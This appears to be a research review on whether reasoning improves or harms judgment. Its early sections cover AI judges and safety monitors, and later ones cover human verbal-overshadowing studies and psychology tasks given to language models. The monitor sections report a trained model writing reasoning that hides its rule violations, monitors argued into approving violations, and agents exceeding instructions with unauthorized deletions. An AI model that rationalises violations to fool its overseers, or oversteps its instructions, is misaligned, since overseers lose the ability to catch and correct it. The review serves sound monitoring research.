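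Adding four true sentences to the start of the reasoning cut the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91% to 61%. When some of those sentences were false, the share fell further, to between 48% and 59%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% with the true sentences and ranged from 8% to 23% when some were false. Most of the drop therefore came from adding the sentences rather than from making some of them false.

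The insertions also led judges to reject correct answers. About 45% of the answers were correct, but DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of all answers after the true sentences were inserted. Position also mattered, since Qwen3-8B still accepted 86% of answers when the same sentences came at the end of the reasoning. These judges seem to have accepted or rejected answers based on how smoothly the reasoning read, without reliably checking it.

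### Does the judge's own reasoning protect it?

A judge that reasons might notice weaknesses that one answering directly misses. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested models on a related task with thinking on and off. The models read a workplace group chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains, and then gave their own estimate. The sources were colleagues and outside organizations rather than AI models, but the task also involved deciding how much weight to give a claim and its justification.

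One source, an analyst, presented the claim as only a number, with a sound method and valid statistics, or with the same method and impossible statistics. In one example of the impossible statistics, a survey of 2,400 accounts supposedly put retention between 74.97% and 75.03%. A sample of that size would normally give a range of about 73.3% to 76.7%.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

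influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's number and c is the average of the other sources. If the analyst says 49%, the others average 82% and the model estimates 55%, the influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82. A score of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number.

The team ran four models in both modes, with the analyst disagreeing with everyone else. In every case, the analyst had more influence when describing a sound method with valid statistics than when giving only a number.

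| Model | Increase in influence, thinking off | Increase in influence, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Qwen's larger increase with thinking on is not a sign of worse judgment, because thinking made it give less weight to unsupported numbers and didn't change the weight it gave to well-described claims. The more troubling result is that impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones, within 0.03, for every model, whether thinking was on or off.

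When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the analyst anyway. Sonnet 4.5 called one such range "suspicious" and still gave the analyst "significant weight".

However, the comparison of the two modes combines three topics, and the models did better on retention, where the flaw was easiest to see. On that topic, with thinking on, neither Sonnet nor Opus relied on the analyst more when the statistics were impossible than when there were none. In the marketing version, the models rarely found the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone, so they may have failed in the chat because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Thinking may therefore help with obvious flaws, even though the combined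 figures don't show it.

Telling the models to check the statistics didn't solve the problem either. Sonnet's reliance on the analyst fell about as much when the statistics were valid (0.17) as when they were impossible (0.15), so the instruction didn't make it better at telling them apart.

### What a monitor should see

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied a monitor that reads reasoning written in defense of a bad answer. They trained Llama 3 8B toward behaviors such as recommending an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, and gave it written rules requiring the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and wrote reasoning that made its answers seem to follow them. In one case, the rules favored long-term benefit, but the model justified the immediate reward by reasoning that the user might not need the larger one in a year.

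The monitor was an untrained copy of the same Llama model. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the rules and the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. A larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning on, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. The two monitors also differed in size and training, so this doesn't show that reasoning alone made the difference.

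These counts show that reading the reasoning can worsen a monitor's judgment, but not whether it does so on balance. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor missed only after seeing the reasoning, but not those it caught only after seeing it. Some of the growth in the counts probably came from the increasing number of violations. They ran each experiment once, on short questions rather than an agent's work.

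Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and command results from its coding monitor. The company was concerned that an agent could argue a monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action. When Anthropic let the monitor read the agent's messages and the command results, it did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions. Anthropic added both at once, and they made the record longer, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's arguments.

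A version of the monitor that saw even less, only the commands and not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's choice suits cases in which the action reveals the problem. It works less well when each action looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals the aim, so Anthropic regards a reasoning monitor as a complement to its action monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well monitors perform when given actions only, reasoning only and both, and that they include a test in which the agent's reasoning is biased. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some such comparison, but their tasks and measures differ too much to compare the companies directly.

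How much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor may also change from one model to the next. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A monitor that relied on earlier models' reasoning might therefore catch less when it watches a newer model.

### Giving the monitor more reasoning effort

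*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety company Apollo Research, is the most direct test of an agent monitor's own reasoning. The company inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions, into records of real coding sessions. Sixteen models read the resulting 2,904 records and rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 10, once with thinking set high and once with it off or as low as the model allowed.

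Apollo compared the ratings with reference scores using rank correlation and average error. Rank correlation measures how closely a monitor's ordering of the records by severity matches the reference order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Average error measures how far its ratings are from the reference scores, which is what Apollo means by calibration in absolute terms.

Thinking raised the rank correlation of small models by about 0.06 to 0.09, from 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.012, reaching 0.90, although its average error fell by 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.5 ranked the records no better with thinking, and its average error fell by 0.05 points, while each rating cost $0.10 more.

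In both modes, the monitors had to write a detailed explanation, and they typically gave their score 60% to 80% of the way through it. Apollo suggests that the explanation already provided most of the benefit of thinking. The experiment therefore compared some reasoning with more, and doesn't show that strong monitors can do without reasoning. It also did not vary whether the monitor could see the agent's reasoning.

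A monitor can rank failures well and still give scores that are too low. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full process on live company data. The reference score was 8. Opus 4.8, the best single model at ranking the records, gave it 5, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7. A rule that sent everything scored 7 or higher to a person would have caught the failure with GPT-5.5 and missed it with Opus.

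Running the same model again did little to correct such errors, because a model that scores too low tends to do so every time. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85. The best single-model result on each measure was 0.90. Apollo chose and tested the pair on the same records, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

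The reference scores also came from AI models, but these models were given the failure Apollo had inserted, and the scoring process included several rounds of review. Apollo adjusted the process until its results matched the team's own view in 99 of 100 cases. A monitor could still score well partly by sharing the reference models' biases.

### How much of the detector evidence covers agents

Very little of the evidence on detectors comes from tests of agent monitors. The experiments in which reasoning reduced recall at low false positive rates used chatbot messages and answers to questions. Apollo's experiment used agents, but it measured severity ratings across the whole scale rather than recall at a low false positive rate.

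Anthropic's coding monitor operates at a low false positive rate, and its recall falls after the reasoning stage. That fall doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, because the two stages have different instructions and the reasoning stage can't raise recall. It can only clear actions that the first filter flagged.

Anthropic reviewed the missed actions and found that in most of them, the monitor recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Reasoning may have led the monitor to find permission where there was none, but a monitor that judged without reasoning could make the same mistake.

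Strict limits on false positives are especially important for agents because a single task can involve many actions. If an agent sends 200 harmless commands to a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. At a 1% rate, it is about 87%. Anthropic makes these errors less disruptive by letting the agent try another approach after a block, and it brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

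A direct test would run one monitor on the same actions and instructions, with and without reasoning, and compare recall at the same low false positive rate. It would need many more examples than Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, where one action changes recall by about two percentage points.

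## Verbal overshadowing: when describing a face or a taste harms judgment

Since 1990, psychologists have tested whether describing something makes people worse at judging it. In the usual experiment, two groups see or taste the same thing. One group then describes it while the other does an unrelated task, and both try to recognize it afterward. The people who wrote a description often do worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

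The comparison with AI judges is loose, because a witness works from memory while an AI judge still has the whole item in its input when it gives its verdict. But the research on people has dealt with how to tell poorer judgment from greater caution, a problem that also affects AI detectors.

### The filmed robbery

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed participants a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half the participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, and the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight men and tried to pick out the robber. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 (38.6%) chose correctly, compared with 28 (63.6%) of the 44 who had listed states.

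In a later experiment, participants wrote the description right after the video and then spent ten minutes on another task before the line-up. The gap was similar: 71.1% of participants were correct without a description and 48.6% with one. But each group had fewer than 40 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from less than 1 percentage point to 44.

The finding surprised psychologists because rehearsing something in words usually helps people remember it. According to the review *Why do words hurt*, later experiments found the same effect with colors, music, voices and abstract figures, though some attempts to repeat the result with faces failed. A 2001 meta-analysis of line-up studies estimated the average loss at about 12 points. That estimate may have been too high, since the published studies contained more statistically significant results than such small samples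 should produce, which suggests that some failures went unpublished.

### A replication with an accidental second experiment

In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the robbery experiment in 31 laboratories to determine the size of the effect. Schooler supplied the original video and photographs, and every laboratory registered its plans before collecting data.

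The organizers meant to copy the first experiment, in which the description came just before the line-up, but their instructions mistakenly put it straight after the video. After one laboratory spotted the error, 22 laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order. They decided to do this before anyone had analyzed the first results.

| Order of events | Laboratories | Picked the robber: no description / description | Difference, with 95% interval |
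|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, line-up | 31 | 55% / 51% | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, line-up | 22 | 54% / 38% | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |

In the intended order, describing the robber lowered the success rate in all 22 laboratories, by between 1 and 29 percentage points. In the accidental order, no laboratory found a statistically clear effect, and in ten the people who wrote descriptions did better. The pooled data still showed a small loss, but someone who only counted how many laboratories found the effect would have concluded that it wasn't real.

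Changing the order changed two delays. In the intended order, people waited 20 minutes before describing the robber and then saw the line-up immediately. In the accidental order, they described him immediately and then waited before seeing the line-up. The larger effect could therefore come from describing a fading memory, from going straight from the description to the line-up, or from both.

The difference matters to the police. Witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime, so if a delay before the description causes the harm, many identifications are at risk. But they also rarely see a line-up right after giving a description, so if the harm depends on that, it will seldom arise.

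### Replaced memories, changed processing or more caution

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first thought that the description interfered with the visual memory. A witness who writes "dark hair, thin face, about thirty" creates a second, cruder record of the robber, which gets in the way when the witness tries to recall the face. On this account, people who write worse descriptions should do worse at the line-up, but studies of faces mostly failed to find that connection. The account also can't easily explain why, in another experiment, describing one face made people worse at recognizing other faces they had not described.

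Such results led to a second explanation, set out in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002). People normally recognize a face as a whole, including how its features fit together, and this is hard to put into words. Writing a description gets them into the habit of checking features one at a time, and they carry this habit into the line-up. They still have the visual memory but use it less. This would explain why the harm extends to faces they didn't describe. *When do words hurt?* reports that the demands of the final memory test can weaken or even reverse the effect. The same explanation would account for this, since some tests suit a feature-by-feature approach.

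Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, proposed a third explanation. Trying to describe a face may make people realize how little they remember, so they become more reluctant to pick anyone from a line-up. This explanation doesn't require any change in the memory or in how people use it. In their study, people who had described the culprit were less willing to choose someone from a line-up, whether or not it included him.

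The 1990 experiments and the replication can't rule out extra caution as the explanation, because the robber was in every line-up. "Not present" was therefore always wrong, and extra caution alone would lower the success rate. The replication shows a sign of such caution. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to have said "not present" and less likely to have picked an innocent man. The difference was about 12 points in the accidental order and 15 in the intended one. Schooler's commentary on the replication, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), calls its results "unequivocal support" for verbal overshadowing. The results firmly establish that people who describe the robber pick him less often, but not that they become worse at telling him apart from other men.

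### Telling caution from poorer discrimination

To separate greater caution from poorer discrimination, an experimenter has to count false identifications as well as correct ones. If people have only become more cautious, both will fall. If they have become worse at discriminating, they will make fewer correct identifications for any given rate of false ones.

In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes repeated the robbery experiment with this addition. Some participants saw a line-up of six men, with or without the robber. Others saw a single photograph of either the robber or an innocent man, as when police show a witness only one suspect. For line-ups, the table's third column gives the estimated chance that a witness would pick one particular innocent man.

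| Test, and when people wrote the description | Picked the robber when present: no description / description | Picked an innocent man: no description / description | Discrimination after describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up, right after the video | 49% / 52% | 11% / 9% | No clear change |
| Line-up, 20 minutes later | 62% / 38% | 9% / 7% | Worse |
| One photograph, right after the video | 65% / 57% | 29% / 18% | No clear change |
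| One photograph, 20 minutes later | 68% / 43% | 25% / 17% | Worse |

Signal detection theory gives a separate number to each kind of change. Let H be the share of guilty men identified and F the share of innocent men identified. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

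A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter criterion for saying "yes".

When people who saw one photograph described the robber right after the video, c rose from 0.08 to 0.37 and d′ rose from 0.94 to 1.09, though the small rise in d′ could be due to chance. They became more cautious but no worse at telling guilty from innocent. When they described him 20 minutes later, c rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.78, so they became more cautious and also worse at telling guilty from innocent.

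These values are based only on the final yes-or-no choices. Wilson and colleagues also used people's confidence ratings to estimate how correct and false identifications would trade off under stricter or looser criteria, much as an operator might vary a monitor's threshold. They reached the same conclusion for both line-ups and single photographs.

Clare and Lewandowsky were therefore right that describing a face makes people more cautious. But caution can't explain the whole effect when the description comes late.

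Wilson and colleagues suggest that the delay matters because people forget distinctive details first. After 20 minutes, witnesses used fewer words that could distinguish the robber from the other men, such as "chin" or "wavy", but about as many general ones, such as "white" or "male". If they then rely on what they just wrote, they will look for features that every man in the line-up shares.

To test whether the later descriptions were less useful, the team gave them to people who had never seen the video. About 9 of 63 readers picked the robber from an early description, compared with 2 of 65 from a late one. The difference is statistically significant, but even the early descriptions barely helped, since guessing among the eight photographs would succeed about one time in eight. The experiment didn't show that witnesses rely on their own descriptions at the line-up, but it gives some new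 support to the idea that the words themselves cause part of the harm.

Even after a late description, people who were highly confident in their choice were usually right, which should reassure courts. In line-ups, their identifications were 91% accurate, compared with 95% for confident people who had written no description, and the difference was not significant. With single photographs, both groups were 87% accurate. Describing the robber left fewer people highly confident, but it didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of those who were. By contrast, reasoning led the safety detectors described earlier to give many of their mistakes scores near certainty.

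### The same question for an AI detector

A detector that catches fewer harmful messages after reasoning may just be flagging fewer messages of every kind, which its operator can correct by lowering the threshold. But if it has become worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, no threshold will restore its earlier performance. Chegini and colleagues compared recall at the same false positive rate, so that a shift in how readily the detector flags messages would not affect the comparison.

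The criterion can also move the other way. The 8-billion-parameter search reranker that Lu and colleagues trained to reason had higher recall than the direct one, which looks like an improvement, but it also had more false positives. By the formulas above, c fell from 1.12 to 0.71 and d′ fell from 0.91 to 0.70, so the reranker caught more relevant passages only because it output "true" more readily. The formulas assume bell-shaped scores, which a polarized reranker does not produce, so the fall in d′ is only a rough indication. But the example shows why one rate alone is weak evidence of whether reasoning has helped.

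A single d′ value describes the whole trade-off between hits and false alarms only if the two bell curves it assumes fit the data, and for some detectors they don't. Lynx-8B, for example, ranked items better overall with reasoning but did worse when false alarms were strictly limited.

### Wine drinkers with a palate but no vocabulary

If describing something makes people rely less on what they perceive and more on what they can say, it should most harm those who perceive more than they can express. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found a pattern like this with faces. Describing a face made White participants worse at recognizing White faces but not African American faces, with which they had less practice.

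Skill itself might make a judgment fragile, but Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested the more specific idea that words do harm when a person's perception is much better than their vocabulary. They recruited 107 adults in three groups. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts were mostly wine professionals, and the others had taken several wine courses.

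Each person spent a minute tasting a red wine from an opaque cup. For the next four minutes, they either described it in as much detail as they could or worked on a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three, so a perfect score was 6, and 0 meant that the person couldn't tell the original from the others.

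Describing the wine significantly lowered the intermediates' scores. It made almost no difference to the experts, and the novices did somewhat better, though their improvement could have been chance. Without a description, the intermediates recognized wines about as well as the experts. But on a short quiz about wine terms and facts, they averaged only 1.9 out of 4, compared with 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the novices.

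Another result fits the idea that describing a taste changes what people rely on. In the crossword group, the people who drank red wine most often were best at recognizing the wine they had tasted, while in the group that wrote descriptions, recognition correlated with quiz scores instead.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. Each comparison within a group had only about 12 to 25 people per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on experts. The harm also appeared only with the first wine. When everyone repeated the task with a second wine, the intermediates who wrote descriptions improved by 2.8 points and the effect disappeared, although their descriptions had hardly changed. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people may learn to switch between their words and their memory of the taste.

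A later paper, *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, reports a test of 24 experts and 24 novices. The experts remembered wines better and described smells more accurately, but those who were better at naming smells did not remember them any better. This suggests that experts, like the intermediates, recognize wine mainly by perception. A good vocabulary could still protect experts from verbal overshadowing without improving their memory.

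A well-learned judgment is sometimes vulnerable to verbal overshadowing. This seems to depend on whether the person can describe what they have learned to notice. Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for search rerankers, whose internal states may distinguish more degrees of relevance than their written reasoning expresses.

### Giving reasons for liking a jam

Putting things into words may also harm judgments that don't depend on recognizing something from memory. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to rate different brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not.

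In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think that the two exercises harm judgment in different ways. A person asked for reasons gives the ones that come easily to mind, which may not be the ones that made them like the jam, and then adjusts their opinion to match. For example, someone might mention that a jam is chunky because this is easy to say, and then rate it according to how chunky it is. When a person rates every attribute, the overall ratings move closer together because most options have some good and some bad points, so the best option stands out less. The AI graders and rerankers also made fewer fine distinctions when they reasoned, but their scores moved to the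 extremes instead of the middle.

Experts are a sensible standard for the quality of a jam, but less so for a person's own taste. A student who disagrees with them after some thought may have found out what they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept part of this objection, saying that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons doesn't by itself show harm and that the new attitude could even be better informed. Their case depends on the assumption that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, so that a change has a good chance of being for the worse. This seems reasonable for jam, but much less so for judgments where the first impression is likely to be wrong, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct.

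### The claim that distraction beats deliberation

In 2006, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues took the case against deliberation further. They proposed that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after spending the same time thinking about the choice. In a typical experiment, participants read facts about several cars or apartments, one of which has the most good features. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes, while others do an unrelated puzzle. Their theory is that people can consciously attend to only a few facts at once and give those too much weight, while unconscious thought continues during the puzzle and takes more of the facts into account.

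Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker tested 98 students and found that distraction didn't necessarily lead to better choices. Acker then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence of an advantage from distraction. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) started from conditions that an earlier meta-analysis had identified as favorable to the effect, and still had more failed replications.

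The mixed results had two possible explanations. Either distraction helped only under particular conditions, which the failed studies had missed, or the successes were flukes from small experiments. To decide between these, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran a large experiment with 399 participants, designed to make the effect as likely as possible to appear. They found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis of earlier work showed that the positive results came from studies with relatively small samples. They concluded that "there exists no reliable support" for the claim that a brief distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

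Some researchers had also suggested that doctors might diagnose better after being distracted. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) combined the available studies of experienced and novice clinicians and found no significant benefit.

These failures are evidence against distraction as a substitute for thinking, but they don't show that deliberation improved the choices. They also don't undermine the experiments on faces. The comparison group in those experiments did an unrelated task too, but researchers claimed only that writing a description made memory worse, not that the unrelated task improved it.

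### What has held up

The effect on face recognition has the strongest support. When people describe a face after a delay and then go straight to a line-up, they pick out the right person less often, by about 16 percentage points in the large replication. Experiments that included innocent suspects show that this happens partly because people become more cautious about choosing anyone, and partly because they get worse at telling the right person from an innocent one. When people describe the face immediately, the drop is small and there is no longer evidence that they get worse at telling the two apart. No experiment has yet separated the delay before the description from the delay between the description and the line-up well enough to show which is responsible for the drop.

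The wine and jam results are plausible, but they rest on much smaller samples than the robbery experiment, and neither has been tested on that scale. They are best treated as suggestions that putting thoughts into words might harm judgment when people know more than they can say, or when the easiest reasons to give are not the ones that matter. The claim that distraction improves complex choices failed a large test.

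## Tasks on which thinking hurts people, given to AI models

Tasks that people do worse after thinking in words might also show where reasoning hurts AI models. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues tested this idea by giving models six tasks from psychology, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made most models worse on three of the tasks and had mixed effects on the other three.

The models date from 2024, so their exact scores are mostly of historical interest, but the team's follow-up tests help explain how reasoning goes wrong. The table gives results without and with reasoning on the three tasks where reasoning lowered performance. The last column is the number of passes through a list a model needed to learn it, so higher is worse.

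| Model | Letter strings | Faces | Passes to learn ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% / 64.4% | 64.0% / 51.2% | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% / 62.7% | 44.0% / 29.6% | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% / 67.7% | 97.8% / 94.8% | 2.3 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% / 62.0% | 66.0% / 54.6% | not tested |

### Letter strings from an artificial grammar

In artificial grammar learning, hidden rules generate strings of letters. The rules work like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, and every route from start to finish spells a valid string. People who have seen some valid strings can often tell whether a new one fits, even though they can't state the rules. In some studies, though not all, telling people to look for the rules made them worse at this.

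Liu and colleagues created 100 grammars. For each one, a model saw 15 valid strings and judged 44 new ones, half of them valid. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned, and guessing would score 50%.

In one case, the examples included DGBDC, FDQMUMR and FDMQUQC, and the new string was DGBDQC. Every pair of neighboring letters in the new string also appears in those three examples, which correctly suggests that it is valid. But GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that all the examples had seven letters, and it rejected the new string for having six. Nine of the 15 examples had fewer than seven. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighboring letters raised its accuracy with reasoning only slightly, to 68.4%.

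The paper's headline figure, a larger drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 of the questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. The team couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the models. Still, GPT-4o's score on a set of 440 questions fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned. Even in 2024, reasoning didn't hurt every model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score didn't change significantly.

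*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss on other tasks where a model has to work out a pattern from examples. Across 16 models and nine datasets, models scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. The team tested two explanations for this gap.

One explanation is that reasoning puts a long stretch of text between the examples and the answer. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, their scores generally fell as the recitation got longer. When the team moved the models' reasoning before the examples, much of the loss disappeared.

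The other explanation is that models are bad at putting the pattern into words. When translating an invented language, models found and applied the right rule in only 5.3% of cases, yet they answered 16.7% of the questions correctly after reasoning, so many of the correct answers came despite a wrong rule. Both explanations seem partly right, since on two datasets irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning.

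### Matching faces

In the face task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the people matched the same description of age, hair color and five other features. All six models did worse with reasoning, although the smallest drop, of two points, could be due to chance.

Unlike witnesses, the models didn't have to rely on memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning hurt the models because language is poorly suited to describing faces, but one of their own tests counts against this. When they let the five faces differ in features that are easier to describe, such as age and hair color, reasoning should have done less harm. Instead, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32% on 100 of these problems, more than twice the drop on the main set. GPT-4o may have done worse because it described the pictures wrongly. In one failure, it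 wrote that two different people had the same ear shape and hairstyle.

### A rule with exceptions

The vehicle task gives the clearest evidence of how reasoning does harm. A model saw ten vehicles one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to class A or B, and was then told the correct class. It went through the list up to 15 times, with all the earlier vehicles and answers still in its input.

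Each description included a feature that suggested a cold or warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". This feature predicted the class for eight of the ten vehicles and was wrong for the other two. Each vehicle also had its own license plate, so a model could get every answer right by looking up the plate. Three other features were irrelevant.

Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it needed 12.5 passes on average and often never got them all right. Its accuracy leveled off at about 80%, the score it would get by always following the climate rule and ignoring the exceptions. A general increase in errors would not explain why it leveled off there.

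Liu and colleagues then tried to steer the reasoning with extra instructions. When they told GPT-4o to focus on the license plate, it learned the whole list in only 11 of 30 trials. When they also told it to check first whether it had seen the same plate before, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, just as it did without reasoning. So GPT-4o could use the earlier answers while reasoning, but didn't by default. This fix only works if the person writing the prompt already knows which feature matters.

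Looking for a general rule is often sensible. GPT-4o did better with reasoning on the first pass, when every vehicle was new. Looking for a rule hurt its performance only after it had seen the exceptions and could have remembered them.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported a similar problem in games with hidden rules. Models read records of play and had to state the rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. This evidence is weaker because the study compared different models, and the DeepSeek reasoning model was much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own.

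Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If e is the distance between the belief and the truth, each step changes it as follows:

new e = (1 − γα) · old e − γε

Here γ is how much the step changes the belief, α is how well the step targets the remaining error (from −1 to 1), and ε is random error. Suppose γ is 0.5 and ε is 0. A perfectly aimed step, with α = 1, cuts the error in half. A misdirected step, with α = −0.5, makes it 25% larger, and four such steps make it about 2.4 times as large.

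The team also derives an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which the error grows again. But if γ and the typical α stay constant, the expected error either only rises or only falls as reasoning gets longer, so a turning point requires something to change, such as later steps being less well aimed.

### Where the parallel with people breaks down

One of the other three tasks asks whether two statements can both be true. For example, "If A, then it is always the case that B" contradicts "A, but it is not the case that B". People become worse at noticing the contradiction if they first try to explain how both statements could be true. Reasoning instead raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements.

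Liu and colleagues think this is because models were trained on a lot of formal logic, while the human study deliberately recruited people without that background. This probably explains GPT-4o's gain, but it doesn't explain why reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the same statements from 73.2% to 68.2%, since Gemini was presumably trained on plenty of logic too.

Another task shows two glasses of different shapes, one containing water. The model must choose a water level for the empty glass so that both would start to spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the score of any of the five models, and the team suggests this is because models have no experience of movement for reasoning to disrupt. With only 100 problems and scores between 31% and 42%, the test could easily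 have missed a moderate effect.

The last task is choosing the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. Reasoning mostly helped, which the team attributes to the model having all the statements available. A simpler explanation is that thinking may never have hurt people on this task, since the human version comes from the research on distraction and complex choices that failed a large replication.

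### Does psychology predict failures better than chance?

Finding harm on three of six tasks wouldn't mean much if reasoning often hurt models anyway. To check, Liu and colleagues set their results against 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues, whose work covers a much wider range of tasks. The six psychology tasks gave 50 comparisons, one for each combination of model and test set, so the team drew 50 at random from the 378 and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had an average loss as large as the psychology tasks had, and only 11 had at least as many losses.

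This overstates the certainty, because the 50 results aren't independent. Nine of them come from the same letter-string task, and a task that hurts one model will often hurt others. The evidence is therefore closer to six observations than 50. The 378 comparisons also include a lot of mathematics, where reasoning helps most, so the psychology tasks stand out more easily. A more demanding test would compare those tasks only with others that don't involve mathematics or logic. Psychology looks like a good place to search for failures, but it doesn't reliably predict which tasks will cause them.

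### Newer models

In 2026, researchers tested newer reasoning models on related tasks, with mixed results. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models interpret "some" and "or". When someone says that some students passed, listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, though the sentence would still be literally true if everyone had passed. Thinking pushed 30 of 40 open models toward the literal reading of at least one of the two words. It also pushed GPT-5 toward the literal reading, by about 20 percentage points on each word.

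The team then cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. The share of answers using the everyday reading of "some" rose from 36% with no reasoning to 52% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1% by the end.

Not every model behaved this way. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 less literal, and whether it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more or less literal depended on the format of the question. Thinking also helped some models understand hints and figures of speech better. On one set of indirect answers, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points.

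Anyone extrapolating from people would have predicted the wrong direction here. In some experiments that Kou and colleagues cite, people under time pressure were more willing to accept a sentence like "Some elephants are mammals", which is true only if "some" can mean "all". This suggests people become more literal when they have less time to think, though other researchers dispute this.

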